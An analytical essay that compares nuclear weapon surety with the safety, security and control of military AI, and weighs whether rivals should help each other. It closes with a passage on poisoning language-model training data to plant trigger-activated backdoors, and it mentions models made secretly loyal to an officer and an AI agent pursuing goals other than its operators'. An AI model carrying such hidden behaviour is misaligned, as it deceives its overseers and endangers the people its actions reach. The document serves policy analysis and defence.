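# Safety, security, use control and misalignment as reasons to want a rival's military AI controlled

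## The three parts of nuclear surety and why they matter to a rival

Nuclear surety is the American term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control, meaning control only by the people entitled to use them. The Departments of Defense and Energy share this work, which covers people, information and hardware from a warhead's first design to its retirement. In recent years American officials and researchers have asked whether something similar could keep military artificial intelligence (AI) under control, and whether the United States should help rivals such as Russia and China to achieve it. A partial precedent is the Cold War, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology of the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that stops anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code.

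Helping a rival look after its weapons is odd, and whether it makes sense depends a good deal on which failure the help would prevent.

### Always and never

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its *Nuclear Matters Handbook*, sets the goal that a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the President orders it and never in any other circumstances. Insiders call this the always/never rule. The two requirements conflict. A warhead buried in concrete would never detonate by mistake, but it also wouldn't detonate when ordered. The President could rely on an unlocked warhead on a waiting bomber, but anyone else who got into the cockpit could use it too.

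The department therefore distinguishes reliability, the probability that a weapon works as its designers intended, from safety, which concerns how it fails. In practice, "never" means that before a warhead receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. Designers also trade safety features against performance, so some American warheads lack features that others have, although the department maintains that all meet the safety criteria.

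### Definitions that overlap

The department defines safety as measures to minimize the possibility of a nuclear detonation from accidents, unauthorized actions, errors or acts of nature. Security protects weapons from theft, damage, sabotage, and unauthorized access or use. Use control consists of measures that allow authorized use while guarding against deliberate unauthorized use.

If an officer launches a missile without orders, the launch falls under all three definitions because it is an unauthorized action, an unauthorized use and a deliberate unauthorized use. The categories also overlap in practice. Some warheads carry a sensor that keeps the arming circuit from working until the weapon has gone through the accelerations of flight, and the Department of Defense says this device contributes to both safety and control. The Department of Energy's use control program includes help with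 recovering stolen weapons, which most people would call security. In a footnote, the Department of Defense says the American nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of surety.

Overlap between these categories needn't trouble the people who work on nuclear surety. One government owns the weapons and wants every kind of protection for them, so at worst two offices duplicate each other's work. But a rival might gladly help prevent one kind of failure and have no interest in preventing another, so it needs categories that don't overlap.

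The three parts are easier to tell apart when sorted by cause. Safety covers accidental causes: fires, lightning, faulty sensors and honest mistakes. Security covers people who steal, copy, alter or sabotage the weapon, whether they break in from outside or work on the base. Use control covers people who properly hold the weapon but fire it without authority.

Some cases are still awkward to classify. A technician who smuggles a warhead out of a bunker is a security problem, and a crew that fires the same warhead without orders is a use control problem, although the Department of Defense relies on the same personnel screening to guard against both. A crew that fires because it misread a message has not disobeyed anyone, so its mistake is a safety problem. But each case now fits in one category, which the official definitions do not ensure. AI adds misalignment, a cause that warheads do not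 have, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its operators intend.

### Why a rival's failures can be everyone's problem

A state normally gains when its rival's weapons fail. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), describes an example. Congress created the commission to advise on AI and defense. Russia had sent unmanned ground vehicles with limited autonomy into combat in Syria, and they performed poorly. That gave the United States no reason to help Russia fix them.

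Yet the commission also worried about what unsafe Russian and Chinese systems could do to the United States. It warned that a conflict might escalate against everyone's wishes if a system failed to perform as intended, opposing systems interacted in untested ways, or people and machines misread each other's signals. Automation would also speed up the fighting and leave less time to de-escalate. The commission saw little evidence that America's competitors tested their systems as rigorously as the Pentagon did. That judgment deserves some caution, since it came from an American body and rested partly on what Russia and China had not published, and they may have good testing processes that they keep secret.

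The always/never rule helps to reconcile these two attitudes. A weapon that fails to work on command harms its owner, but one that works without a command can harm anyone. The spillover, meaning the harm to another state, varies enormously even among accidents. It may be almost zero when a missile burns in its own silo, but it is nearly all of the harm when a missile launches itself toward the rival's capital.

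Spillover can also come from a weapon that works perfectly. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines an AI system with authority to attack the satellites that track targets for conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve nuclear forces, the side that loses them may conclude that a strike on its deterrent is coming. The AI is outside the nuclear chain of command but still raises the risk of nuclear war. Surety would not help much here, because the danger comes from the job the owner gave the system and not from a malfunction.

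Lin ends by observing that no nation has an interest in AI that creates catastrophic risks or escapes human control. This is surely right, but two states can agree that a catastrophe would be terrible for both and still disagree about who should bear the burden of preventing it, or about whether those efforts would leave one of them with a better army.

### From nuclear locks to AI

In 2020 Jason Matheny, who then directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on the NSCAI, called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". The phrase suggests a technical device that prevents unauthorized use of a weapon and that both sides would benefit from having.

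The commission took up a version of the idea the following year. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because states had no feasible way to check one another's compliance. Helping a rival lock its weapons avoids some of that difficulty because the rival does not have to give any up. NSCAI recommended that the Departments of Defense and Energy fund research on features to keep sophisticated autonomous weapons from spreading. It had in mind standard ways to stop unauthorized people from using a weapon and ways to stop them from reprogramming it. The commission added that the United States could, if appropriate, share these methods with Russia and China. NSCAI's web summary of the chapter keeps the call for better safeguards but omits the sentence about sharing.

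An endnote to the recommendation cites the sharing of PALs with the Soviet Union, but the commission did not know whether AI has an equivalent. Such a technology would have to reduce the risk of unauthorized or accidental escalation without also significantly improving the system's military performance. The commission advised deciding case by case if one ever appeared.

The recommendation mixes several causes. Stopping an unauthorized user is use control if the user is a disobedient officer and security if the user is a thief. Stopping reprogramming is also security. The endnote adds accidental escalation, which is a safety problem, but neither feature does much to prevent accidents such as a drone mistaking a bus for a missile launcher. The commission's examples were drones and ground vehicles, so its proposal offers little guidance on AI systems that plan operations.

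Four years later, the American research organization RAND took up the comparison in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). RAND accepted the basic argument that the United States may want to keep its competitors safer for its own sake. But it was wary of sharing technology and thought that cooperation on matters such as risk management and incident reporting might be safer.

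### Drones, advisers and agents

Military AI includes at least three kinds of system, and they fail in rather different ways.

Autonomous weapons are the most familiar form of military AI. A person authorizes an attack on a target or group of targets, and the machine completes the remaining steps. NSCAI cites the Blowfish A3, an armed drone that its manufacturer, Ziyan, advertises as capable of autonomous lethal strikes.

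Decision aids don't fire weapons themselves. Lin mentions systems that combine sensor data to warn of an air attack, work out the best flight path for a cruise missile or suggest courses of action to a commander. Their mistakes can hurt people only by affecting what a person decides. That person is a limited safeguard, because people tend to defer to computers, a habit psychologists call automation bias. A commander whose only information comes from the machine also has little to check it against.

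Agents are systems that take a goal, break it into steps and carry out those steps through other software. An agent might read reports, write a plan, send tasks to weapons and revise the plan as events unfold, with no person approving each step. An agent also differs from a warhead physically. Its core is a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. An owner would eventually notice that a stolen warhead was missing, but might not notice that a model had been copied, because the original would still be there.

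To illustrate the differences, suppose that a state uses a planning agent to direct 20 loitering munitions, small drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. A commander releases them for two hours over a square 10 km by 10 km. The agent reads the sensor reports, decides which munition should attack which target, and changes the assignments as the situation changes. The state that owns the agent is the receiving state, which could accept help with controlling the weapon, and its rival is the offering state, which could provide that help.

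If a third of the munitions have bad batteries and drop into a field, the owner has wasted its money, which the offering state welcomes. A navigation fault that shifts every position by two kilometers is a safety failure, because munitions may come down outside the square, on a village or across a border. A hacker who adds a hospital to the target list causes a security failure, as does a militia that copies the agent and runs it on its own drones. A brigade commander with a valid login who releases the munitions without orders causes a use control failure. In a misalignment failure, the equipment works and the right person gives the right order, but the agent pursues something else.

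The same 20 munitions do the damage in nearly all of these cases. The cases differ in who could have prevented the damage and whether the offering state had anything useful to contribute.

### Four questions about help

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks and benefits of cooperating on AI safety depend on the area. They should also depend on which cause of failure the cooperation addresses, and four questions show how the causes differ.

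A self-interested state cares most about who is hurt. If the stray munitions hit only the owner's conscripts, the offering state may feel pity but has no strategic reason to act. If they hit the offering state's own border guards, it has casualties and perhaps a war to deal with. A square along a contested frontier requires the same software as one deep inside the owner's territory, but the risk of spillover is much greater.

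The value of foreign help also depends on what the owner would do unaided. A state whose drones keep killing its own soldiers will try hard to repair them, so foreign help prevents only the harm that would have happened before the state succeeded on its own. RAND considers a similar argument against secrecy, that hoarding American techniques may merely delay China, whose skilled researchers will probably discover most of them eventually. RAND replies that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if progress speeds up. That is a fair reply, but during those months the rival's system also stays less safe than it could have been.

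A remedy may also make the weapon more effective, which was the commission's worry about finding a PAL for AI. This is hard to avoid. In the example, a navigation check that keeps munitions out of the neighboring country will also help more of them hit their targets. RAND cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly and so makes it do more of what its trainers want, whatever that is. Even a remedy that doesn't improve accuracy can change how the owner behaves. American policymakers withheld PALs from Pakistan partly because they feared that firmer control over launch would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness, increasing the overall risk. Similarly, a state that trusts its lock on 20 munitions might release 200.

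Finally, help reveals information about both states. The offering state shares knowledge that could also improve the rival's AI. A test that measures whether a model can help with cyberattacks could be used to train a model to do so, and RAND points out that research on the inner workings of AI systems has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. The receiving state has to disclose enough about its own system for the other state to tailor its help. NSCAI thought that states were unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine the code in their weapons, and the maker of a safeguard might need to know nearly as much as an inspector. The receiving state would also have to consider the risk of hidden access, a secret way for the offering state to disable, read or steer what it supplied.

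Nontechnical help reveals less, and the United States might learn something from China in return. When RAND wrote, all three AI regulations in force in China required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea. A report on the misdirected munitions need not reveal much about the agent that sent them. But because the report would come after the strike, it could only help the owner avoid another one.

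## Preventing accidents

If a navigation fault moves all 20 munitions two kilometers off their square, it is an accident, because nobody attacked the system or disobeyed an order. Nuclear engineers have worked on failures of this kind for decades. One of their ideas, that a weapon should contain parts that break before anything dangerous can happen, suits military AI quite well, but their numerical limits are much harder to apply.

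### How a warhead fails safely

Designers start with the conditions a warhead may face. In a normal environment, it should remain fully reliable. The Department of Defense gives as examples temperatures between minus 180 and plus 155 degrees Fahrenheit, a missile launch that subjects the warhead to ten times the force of gravity, and a two-inch drop in its container. Abnormal environments include plane crashes, lightning, shipboard fires and bullets. A warhead isn't expected to work after a plane crash, but it must not detonate.

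The chance of an unintended nuclear detonation is limited to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, but only under normal conditions. For abnormal conditions, the limit is one in a million per accident. That is a thousand times higher, but it applies only when an accident happens, and most warheads never have one. If a warhead had one chance in a thousand of a serious accident during its lifetime, the two limits would allow the same risk from accidents as from ordinary handling.

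A separate rule, one-point safety, covers cases where something such as a bullet sets off a warhead's ordinary high explosive at a single point. The explosive has to squeeze the nuclear material evenly, and setting it off at one point makes the squeeze lopsided. The chance that this produces a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

To meet these limits, designers mainly try to keep stray electricity away from the parts that set off the weapon. They enclose those parts in a barrier that blocks lightning and power surges, a principle the department calls isolation. Because the weapon must still work when the President orders it to, the barrier includes a switch, called the stronglink, that lets electricity through only after receiving one particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses. Designers choose a pattern that lightning and static electricity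 are very unlikely to produce, a principle called incompatibility, and any other pattern locks the switch in its safe position.

Modern firing sets have two stronglinks with different patterns. A person has to enter the pattern for one of them, and the weapon must not store it. The other usually gets its pattern from sensors that recognize the expected flight path. The two should be independent, so that a flaw that defeats one doesn't defeat the other. If each had a one in a thousand chance of failing in a crash, the chance of both failing would be one in a million, but only if the crash didn't tend to break them together.

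A hot enough fire will eventually destroy any barrier. Designers therefore add weaklinks, parts the weapon needs to detonate, which fail at lower temperatures or weaker shocks than stronglinks do. Ideally, each weaklink sits beside a stronglink so that the same fire reaches both. The warhead can no longer detonate by the time the barrier melts. The department calls this inoperability.

Weaklinks make a weapon safer but can make it less reliable. Every part that can break is another way for the weapon to fail when someone needs it, so an engineer who cared only about reliability would leave weaklinks out. A safety engineer wants the weapon to fail, as long as it fails harmlessly, even if no one is there to intervene.

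The American government's current terms for military AI emphasize reliability. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders agencies to adopt AI faster, defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not intended for. Both terms describe a system that keeps working, whereas a weaklink makes a weapon stop working once conditions are bad enough. The memorandum also calls for systems to be controllable, so that people can monitor and correct them, but that depends on someone watching.

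### After the weapon is armed

For a system that learned to recognize targets from examples, the normal environment is roughly whatever resembles those examples. Fog, smoke, a new model of truck or a column of refugees on tractors may be abnormal. A warhead designer can specify a temperature range and measure whether the warhead is inside it, but nobody can specify normal conditions that way for everything a camera might see over a battlefield. The owner may not discover that conditions were abnormal until the munition hits the wrong thing.

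A more basic difference is that the nuclear criteria stop applying at about the point where the distinctive problem with AI begins. The one-in-a-billion limit lapses once a warhead is armed, because its owner then wants it to detonate. Conventional fuzes already keep a loitering munition from exploding in its crate, but most of the accidents that worry people about autonomous weapons happen after a commander has released the weapon and it is searching for a target.

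The stronglink also loses much of its value at that point. It works because lightning does not resemble the right pattern of pulses. But a munition that attacks whatever looks like a missile launcher gets its final signal from how things on the ground look, and a bus can happen to look like a launcher.

Weaklinks carry over better. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, already requires something like them. An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend, or else break off or get further input from the operator. A munition could therefore disable itself when it leaves the square, when two hours have passed, or when its sensor data is too unfamiliar.

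In the running example, the limit on area may not help. Suppose the navigation fault shifts every position two kilometers to the east. The munitions then search a square that covers 80 square kilometers of the correct one and 20 square kilometers outside it, so on average four of the 20 munitions are out of bounds at any time. But if the software that enforces the boundary uses the same faulty positions, it calculates that all 20 are inside. A nuclear designer would recognize this as a failure of independence. The boundary check needs its own source of position data, such as a second sensor that compares the ground below with a stored map.

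A navigation fault doesn't affect a timer, but a timer only loosely limits where a munition can go. At 100 km/h, a munition with a two-hour timer can fly 200 km. Neither a timer nor an area limit prevents a munition from hitting a bus inside the permitted area during the permitted time.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Keeping the drones within the original area doesn't settle whether they may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The commander judged the tanks as a group, in a situation that has since changed. A weaklink that covered this case would have to detect that change, which is much harder than checking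 a clock.

Switching off can also cause harm. A munition that disables itself in flight still lands somewhere with its explosive on board. An air defense battery that shuts down in confusing conditions leaves the people it protects exposed to real missiles. A warhead can stay inert through almost any accident without endangering anyone nearby, which makes its designers' job easier in this respect.

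### How many tests would be enough

Instead of relying on these arguments, one might test the weapon enough to establish that it is reliable. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

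Testing gets out of hand quickly:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 410 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 410,000 years |

A single failure along the way raises the third figure from three million trials to about 4.7 million.

A drone carrying a few kilograms of explosive doesn't need to meet a warhead's safety standard. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reproduces an engineering scale whose strictest level allows between one failure in 10,000 uses and one in 100,000. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take 30,000 to 300,000 trials without a failure, which a rich state might manage for an important weapon. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that elected governments and regulators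 should decide how much risk is acceptable, as they did with nuclear power, and that AI companies are now making the decision themselves. This seems right for domestic politics, but it is less reassuring to a rival, because even a careful democracy will set the threshold mainly with its own voters in mind, rather than the rival's border guards.

The assumptions behind the calculation are a bigger problem than the number of trials. Trials must reflect the conditions of use, so three million flights over a desert range are poor evidence of how a system would perform over a town in winter. Khlaaf and Myers West similarly object to using general tests of AI models to vouch for military systems. They point out that aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

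Trials must also be independent. Twenty munitions with the same recognition model may all mistake the same bus for a launcher, so testing all 20 may be closer to one trial than to 20. Simulation can supply millions of trials cheaply, but all of them are subject to the simulator's errors. Strictly speaking, the count of trials also starts again if the owner retrains the model.

Nuclear designers avoid most of this problem because they rely on physical understanding rather than on counting failures. If a weaklink fails at a temperature that the stronglink easily survives, they can heat a modest number of each and conclude that the weaklink will also fail first in a hotter fire they haven't tested. They don't have to burn a million warheads to reach this conclusion, but it is only as reliable as their understanding of the physics.

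A learned component permits much less of this. A recognition model that works in both light and heavy fog may still fail in moderate fog when the sun is low, because nothing guarantees that its mistakes change smoothly with the weather. For some models, researchers can prove that slight changes to an image's pixels won't alter the output. Such proofs help against some kinds of noise, but they can't show that a model will recognize a bus in every picture of one, because nobody can define that set of pictures mathematically.

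Physical arguments are valid for the parts around the model. A munition that runs out of fuel comes down regardless of its software's output, and a fuze with its own clock can make the explosive safe after two hours even if the planning agent keeps assigning targets. Such parts limit where and when an accident can happen, but they don't establish how often the model will choose the wrong target within those limits. Assurance about target choice still has to come from testing or from a person who checks the target before the munition dives.

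### Accidents on the record

Automated weapons have killed the wrong people several times, although the best-documented cases involve older systems that followed written rules rather than models trained on data.

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad. The battery also lacked communications that could have given it a wider view of the airspace, and the jet did not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later, a Patriot system and its operators mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and Patriots shot it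 down, killing the pilot.

In 2007 an automated anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during a South African exercise at Lohatla, killing nine soldiers and wounding more than a dozen. The official explanation was a mechanical fault, though early speculation centered on the gun's software.

The worst case was in 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had a highly automated combat system called Aegis. The Navy's investigation found that the system correctly displayed the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported that the plane was descending toward them, as an attacking fighter might. This too was an honest mistake, and therefore a safety failure.

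A more accurate recognition model might have saved the Tornado. It would have been less help to the airliner, because the people who shot it down misread a system that was working correctly, and it would not have helped the soldiers at Lohatla at all. So even if AI becomes very good at telling buses from launchers, militaries will still need sound mechanical parts and displays that a frightened person can read correctly within a minute.

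### American rules for testing

The main American rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing of hardware and software, including against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon functions as anticipated and that failures are rare and have limited consequences. The armed services must also watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests. A senior official must oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive gives no figure comparable to one in a million.

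Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Some defensive weapons can skip that review, including operator-supervised systems that protect a base against sudden attacks by missiles or other objects. A Patriot battery would probably qualify. The exemption is understandable because such systems have been in use for decades and are meant to shoot at objects rather than people, but the Tornado and the F/A-18 that Patriots shot down had people aboard. Exempt weapons must still be tested, but senior officials have one less chance to ask whether the tests covered friendly jets with broken transponders.

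The planning agent in the running example may fall outside the rules. The directive covers only weapon systems, and according to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps would fit. If the department treated the agent only as planning software, it might test the 20 munitions thoroughly but barely test the agent that directs them.

In June 2026 a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but the department does not seem to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum still requires testing and evaluation, but it also calls for national security staff to get the most advanced commercial models without delay.

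A memorandum on counter-drone weapons shows how the department, now also known as the Department of War, hopes to move faster. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. They must also treat delay as an operational risk. Skipping a repeat review is sensible for a gun that hasn't changed, but relevant changes are harder to identify when a system has a learned component. The same model on the same drone may face a new risk after the leaves fall, because its surroundings look different.

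Military AI projects do not always follow the written rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. The office surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system operationally, which may mean the teams had looked for them. More worrying, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Without monitoring, nobody will notice when conditions no longer match those in the tests. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

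Congress may write some of this into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. It would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, set testing criteria, and require fail-safe mechanisms that let a person take manual control. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon had just proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the full Senate had not taken up the bill by mid-November. The bill will expire if Congress doesn't finish work on it by January 3, 2027.

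Meanwhile, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, quotes US military targeting doctrine from April 2026 on the possibility that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true for now, but the doctrine suggests it will become harder to keep a person checking the target before a munition strikes.

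### Whether a rival should help

An owner whose weapons hurt its own troops has reason to fix them without help, and the record partly supports this. Three of the four incidents above killed people on the owner's side, and a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later urged changes to give Patriot operators more control, without a rival having to offer anything. But those three incidents killed 12 people in total, while the fourth, involving the *Vincennes*, killed 290, none of them on the owner's side.

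The answer is similarly mixed in the running example. If the square lies on a contested frontier, with the owner's forces to the west and the offering state's to the east, a fault could send munitions east over the offering state's border guards or west over the owner's trenches. The owner also suffers nearly all the accidents in storage, at launch and on the way to the square, so its troops are probably harmed most often. But if the munitions hit a bus inside the square, the victims may be villagers whom neither army is trying very hard to protect. The offering state may also mistake a stray munition for a deliberate attack, because a crater doesn't show whether the strike was intended.

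The owner's incentive to fix a fault also depends on noticing it. Suppose that a combination of weather and terrain causes the navigation error once in 10,000 flights. An owner that runs 300 test flights has a 97% chance of never seeing the error, and would then believe the weapon is sound. Foreign help would be most useful for rare faults, especially those that appear near a border or in a crisis, where the owner has little experience. A rival that had seen a similar fault in its own drones could help the owner prevent an accident that might also harm the rival.

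Making a weapon safer can make it more or less effective, depending on the remedy. Suppose that of the 20 munitions, 14 hit missile launchers, two hit buses and four find nothing. Better recognition software might send the two stray munitions to launchers instead, raising launcher hits from 14 to 16. A cutoff that disables a munition whenever its surroundings look unfamiliar might spare both buses but also stop three of the attacks on launchers, leaving 11. The figures are invented, but the two states' interests do conflict, because the state offering the remedy would much rather give the cutoff and the state receiving it would much rather have the software.

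Nuclear designers face a milder version of this choice with insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident than the conventional kind but is also heavier and bulkier. Some American warheads do without it for that reason. A state that makes such compromises with its own hydrogen bombs can hardly expect a rival to accept a cutoff that loses it three launchers in every release. The rival could also accept the cutoff in peacetime and remove it on the first day of a war. The offering state would still be better off than before, because an accident is most likely to start a war when the two sides aren't already fighting.

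An independent check could partly address the navigation fault by disarming the explosive when two sensors disagree, without correcting the munitions' positions. This would not improve their aim, but it might give the owner the confidence to fly closer to the border.

Rivals can share general safety methods more easily than safety information about particular weapons, because the methods reveal less. The formula for how many trials a test needs is in textbooks, and the Pentagon has published Directive 3000.09, so Chinese and Russian engineers can already read it. They would learn more from a list of the conditions in which American recognition models fail, but they could also use that list to hide missile launchers. The receiving state has the same reason to keep its own models' failures secret. The two states could still exchange designs for boundary checks, timers and fuzes, which require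 little information about the model they guard against.

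## Protecting against theft, tampering and insiders

A boundary check with its own sensor will catch a navigation fault, but it won't stop a technician who has taken a bribe to alter the stored map. Security deals with insiders like that technician and with outsiders who break in, copy the software or corrupt it before delivery. Nuclear guards have good methods against both, but many of those methods assume that the weapon is heavy and that somebody will notice when it is gone.

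### How guards protect a warhead

The Department of Defense has two basic rules for guarding nuclear weapons. Guards must deny unauthorized people access, and if that fails, they must do whatever is necessary to regain control of the weapon immediately. The department divides the work into five tasks: deter, detect, delay, deny and defeat. Patrols and sensors detect intruders as far from the weapon as possible, and barriers delay them while guards respond. The guards use terrain, buildings and technology to deny the intruders surprise and cover. If the intruders reach the weapon, the guards have to defeat them and take it back. A site that visibly does this well should deter most people from trying.

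Guards have to stop an intruder before he reaches what they are protecting, so it matters where sensors detect him. Suppose he trips a sensor at the fence and needs another ten minutes to cut into the bunker. Guards who take six minutes to arrive will get there in time. If the only sensor is inside the bunker, the same guards will probably be too late. The department stages mock attacks to test its defenses.

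Fences can't protect nuclear weapons from people who are allowed inside, so the Departments of Defense and Energy screen people before giving them unescorted access. They investigate each candidate's background, check their health, personnel file and qualifications, and interview them, which gives candidates a chance to disclose anything that might count against them. Officials periodically reassess the people they approve and remove those who no longer meet the standard.

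Screening will eventually miss someone, so a two-person rule also applies. At least two screened people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

Both measures work much better with a small workforce. Suppose each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of turning traitor each year, independently of the others. Under the two-person rule, a theft would need at least two traitors. Among 20 people, the chance of at least one traitor is 2%, and the chance of at least two is about one in 5,000. Among 500 people, the chance of at least one is 39%, and the chance of at least two is 9%. These figures are invented, and they somewhat overstate the danger from pairs, because two traitors would still have to find each other and work the same shift. But one traitor may recruit another, so the chances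 may not be independent.

AI developers often give many people access to a model. Some experts interviewed for RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

### Stealing a copy

The second nuclear rule is hard to apply to a copied model, because guards can't regain control of a file that may already be on a dozen computers in another country. They may not even know it was stolen, since copying leaves the original in place. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. By early 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

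RAND counted 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, exposed passwords and armed break-ins. It then proposed five security levels (SL), each defined by the attackers it should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | 2 |
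| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet possible to achieve. A task force of engineers and security specialists has since begun to work out what it would require. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Much of the draft resembles nuclear security. It calls for a network with no outside connections, five tiers of personnel vetting, two approvals for critical operations and two people present in the most sensitive areas. The task force hopes that AI companies can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but it calls the draft preliminary and doubts that private vetting will be good enough without government help.

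As a substitute for the thick bunker door, the draft also suggests physically limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. One terabyte, a plausible size for a large model, takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second it takes three months, and someone may notice in that time. A small model of 20 gigabytes would still take less than two days at that slower rate. Some experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

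A secure data center could protect the planning agent in the running example if the agent stays at headquarters, but the munitions carry their recognition model into enemy territory. If four of the 20 find nothing to attack, each may come down intact with a copy of the model on board. In 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone and later displayed what it said was a working copy of the aircraft. Some nuclear weapons have a device that senses tampering and automatically destroys critical components. A similar device could erase a munition's model. If the device fails, the enemy can study what the model overlooks and disguise its missile launchers accordingly.

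The owner can still reduce the value of a stolen model by retraining its own to remove the old weaknesses. Retraining is expensive, and the owner then has to test the new model. The owner must also know that the theft happened.

Thieves can try to reproduce a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training a weaker model on its outputs. Companies routinely distill their own models, but Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies distilled its Claude models without permission. They allegedly used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American agencies accused six China-based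 firms of similar campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

Distillation threatens a targeting model, which the public cannot query, less than it threatens the commercial models that armies build on. It is hard to say how much a rival gains from copying those models, because the rival's own development work also contributes to its results. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* makes this point about Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model whose makers American officials accuse of distillation.

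Know-how is even harder to guard. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal a valuable technique. They recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. The advice is sound, but researchers who can't talk to one another make slower progress. The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race* gives an example of insider theft. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account while building companies in China. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

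### Tampering before delivery

A saboteur usually has to get near a warhead to damage it. Someone who wants to sabotage a model has more opportunities, because the model learns from data its owner didn't write, runs on parts other companies made and receives updates throughout its life. An officer preparing a coup might even make the model secretly loyal to himself.

The best evidence about tampering with training data comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document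 contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that a successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense.

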